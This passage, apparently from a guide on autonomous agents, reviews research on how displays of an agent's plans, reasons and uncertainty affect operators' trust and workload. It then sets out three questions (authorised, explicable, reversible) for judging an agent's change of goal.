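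### Showing operators the agent's reasons

An operator who has to approve a goal change or answer an objection needs to see some of the agent's reasoning. Researchers often base displays of this reasoning on a model with three levels of information: the agent's current goal and plan, its reasons, and its predictions with their uncertainty. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews five studies of such displays. In the most informative study, by Mercado and colleagues, participants directed unmanned vehicles and had to accept or reject an agent's recommended plan.

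| What the display showed | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Reasons helped with both decisions, while information about uncertainty helped mostly when the agent was wrong. This is direct evidence of better-calibrated trust, meaning people relied on the agent more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

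A rise in trust alone is weaker evidence, because the agent may not deserve that trust. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 participants watched for threats while monitoring a simulated version of the robot that accompanies soldiers. With more informative displays, they understood the robot's situation better and trusted it more, without a detectable increase in workload. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016), results were best when the display showed plans, reasons and predicted outcomes. Also displaying uncertainty brought no further gain.

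More information can also do harm. In another study that Bhaskara reviewed, participants accepted fewer bad recommendations when they were given reasons, but this benefit disappeared if they were also shown when the agent had received its information.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 US Army aviators who performed several tasks at once while automation offered to take over some of them, or took them over without asking, depending on estimated workload. Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and did not significantly increase trust. Voluntary handovers helped aviators keep track of the situation and rely on the automation more appropriately. The system reassigned tasks and did not choose goals, so the results may not carry over to goal changes, but they suggest that a busy operator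 may benefit more from a request for consent than from a constant display of reasons. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations selectively or on demand.

### Judging a particular change

A reviewer can put three questions to any change of goal, such as the survey vehicle's retreat after a ping.

1. Was it authorised? The operator's orders should cover this kind of goal in this kind of situation. An order to retreat when the probability of a hostile vessel exceeds 0.1 covers a retreat at 0.32.
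2. Is it explicable? The log should contain the evidence, the explanation, the rival goals and their values, so that another person can work out why the agent switched. Goal drift fails this test because the agent never made a recorded decision.
3. Is it reversible? The log should also show whether the agent can return to the old goal, by when, and at what cost. The vehicle can resume its survey until 16:50, but it can't undo having surfaced beside a hostile vessel. For a change like that, the operator's authorisation should name the specific case.
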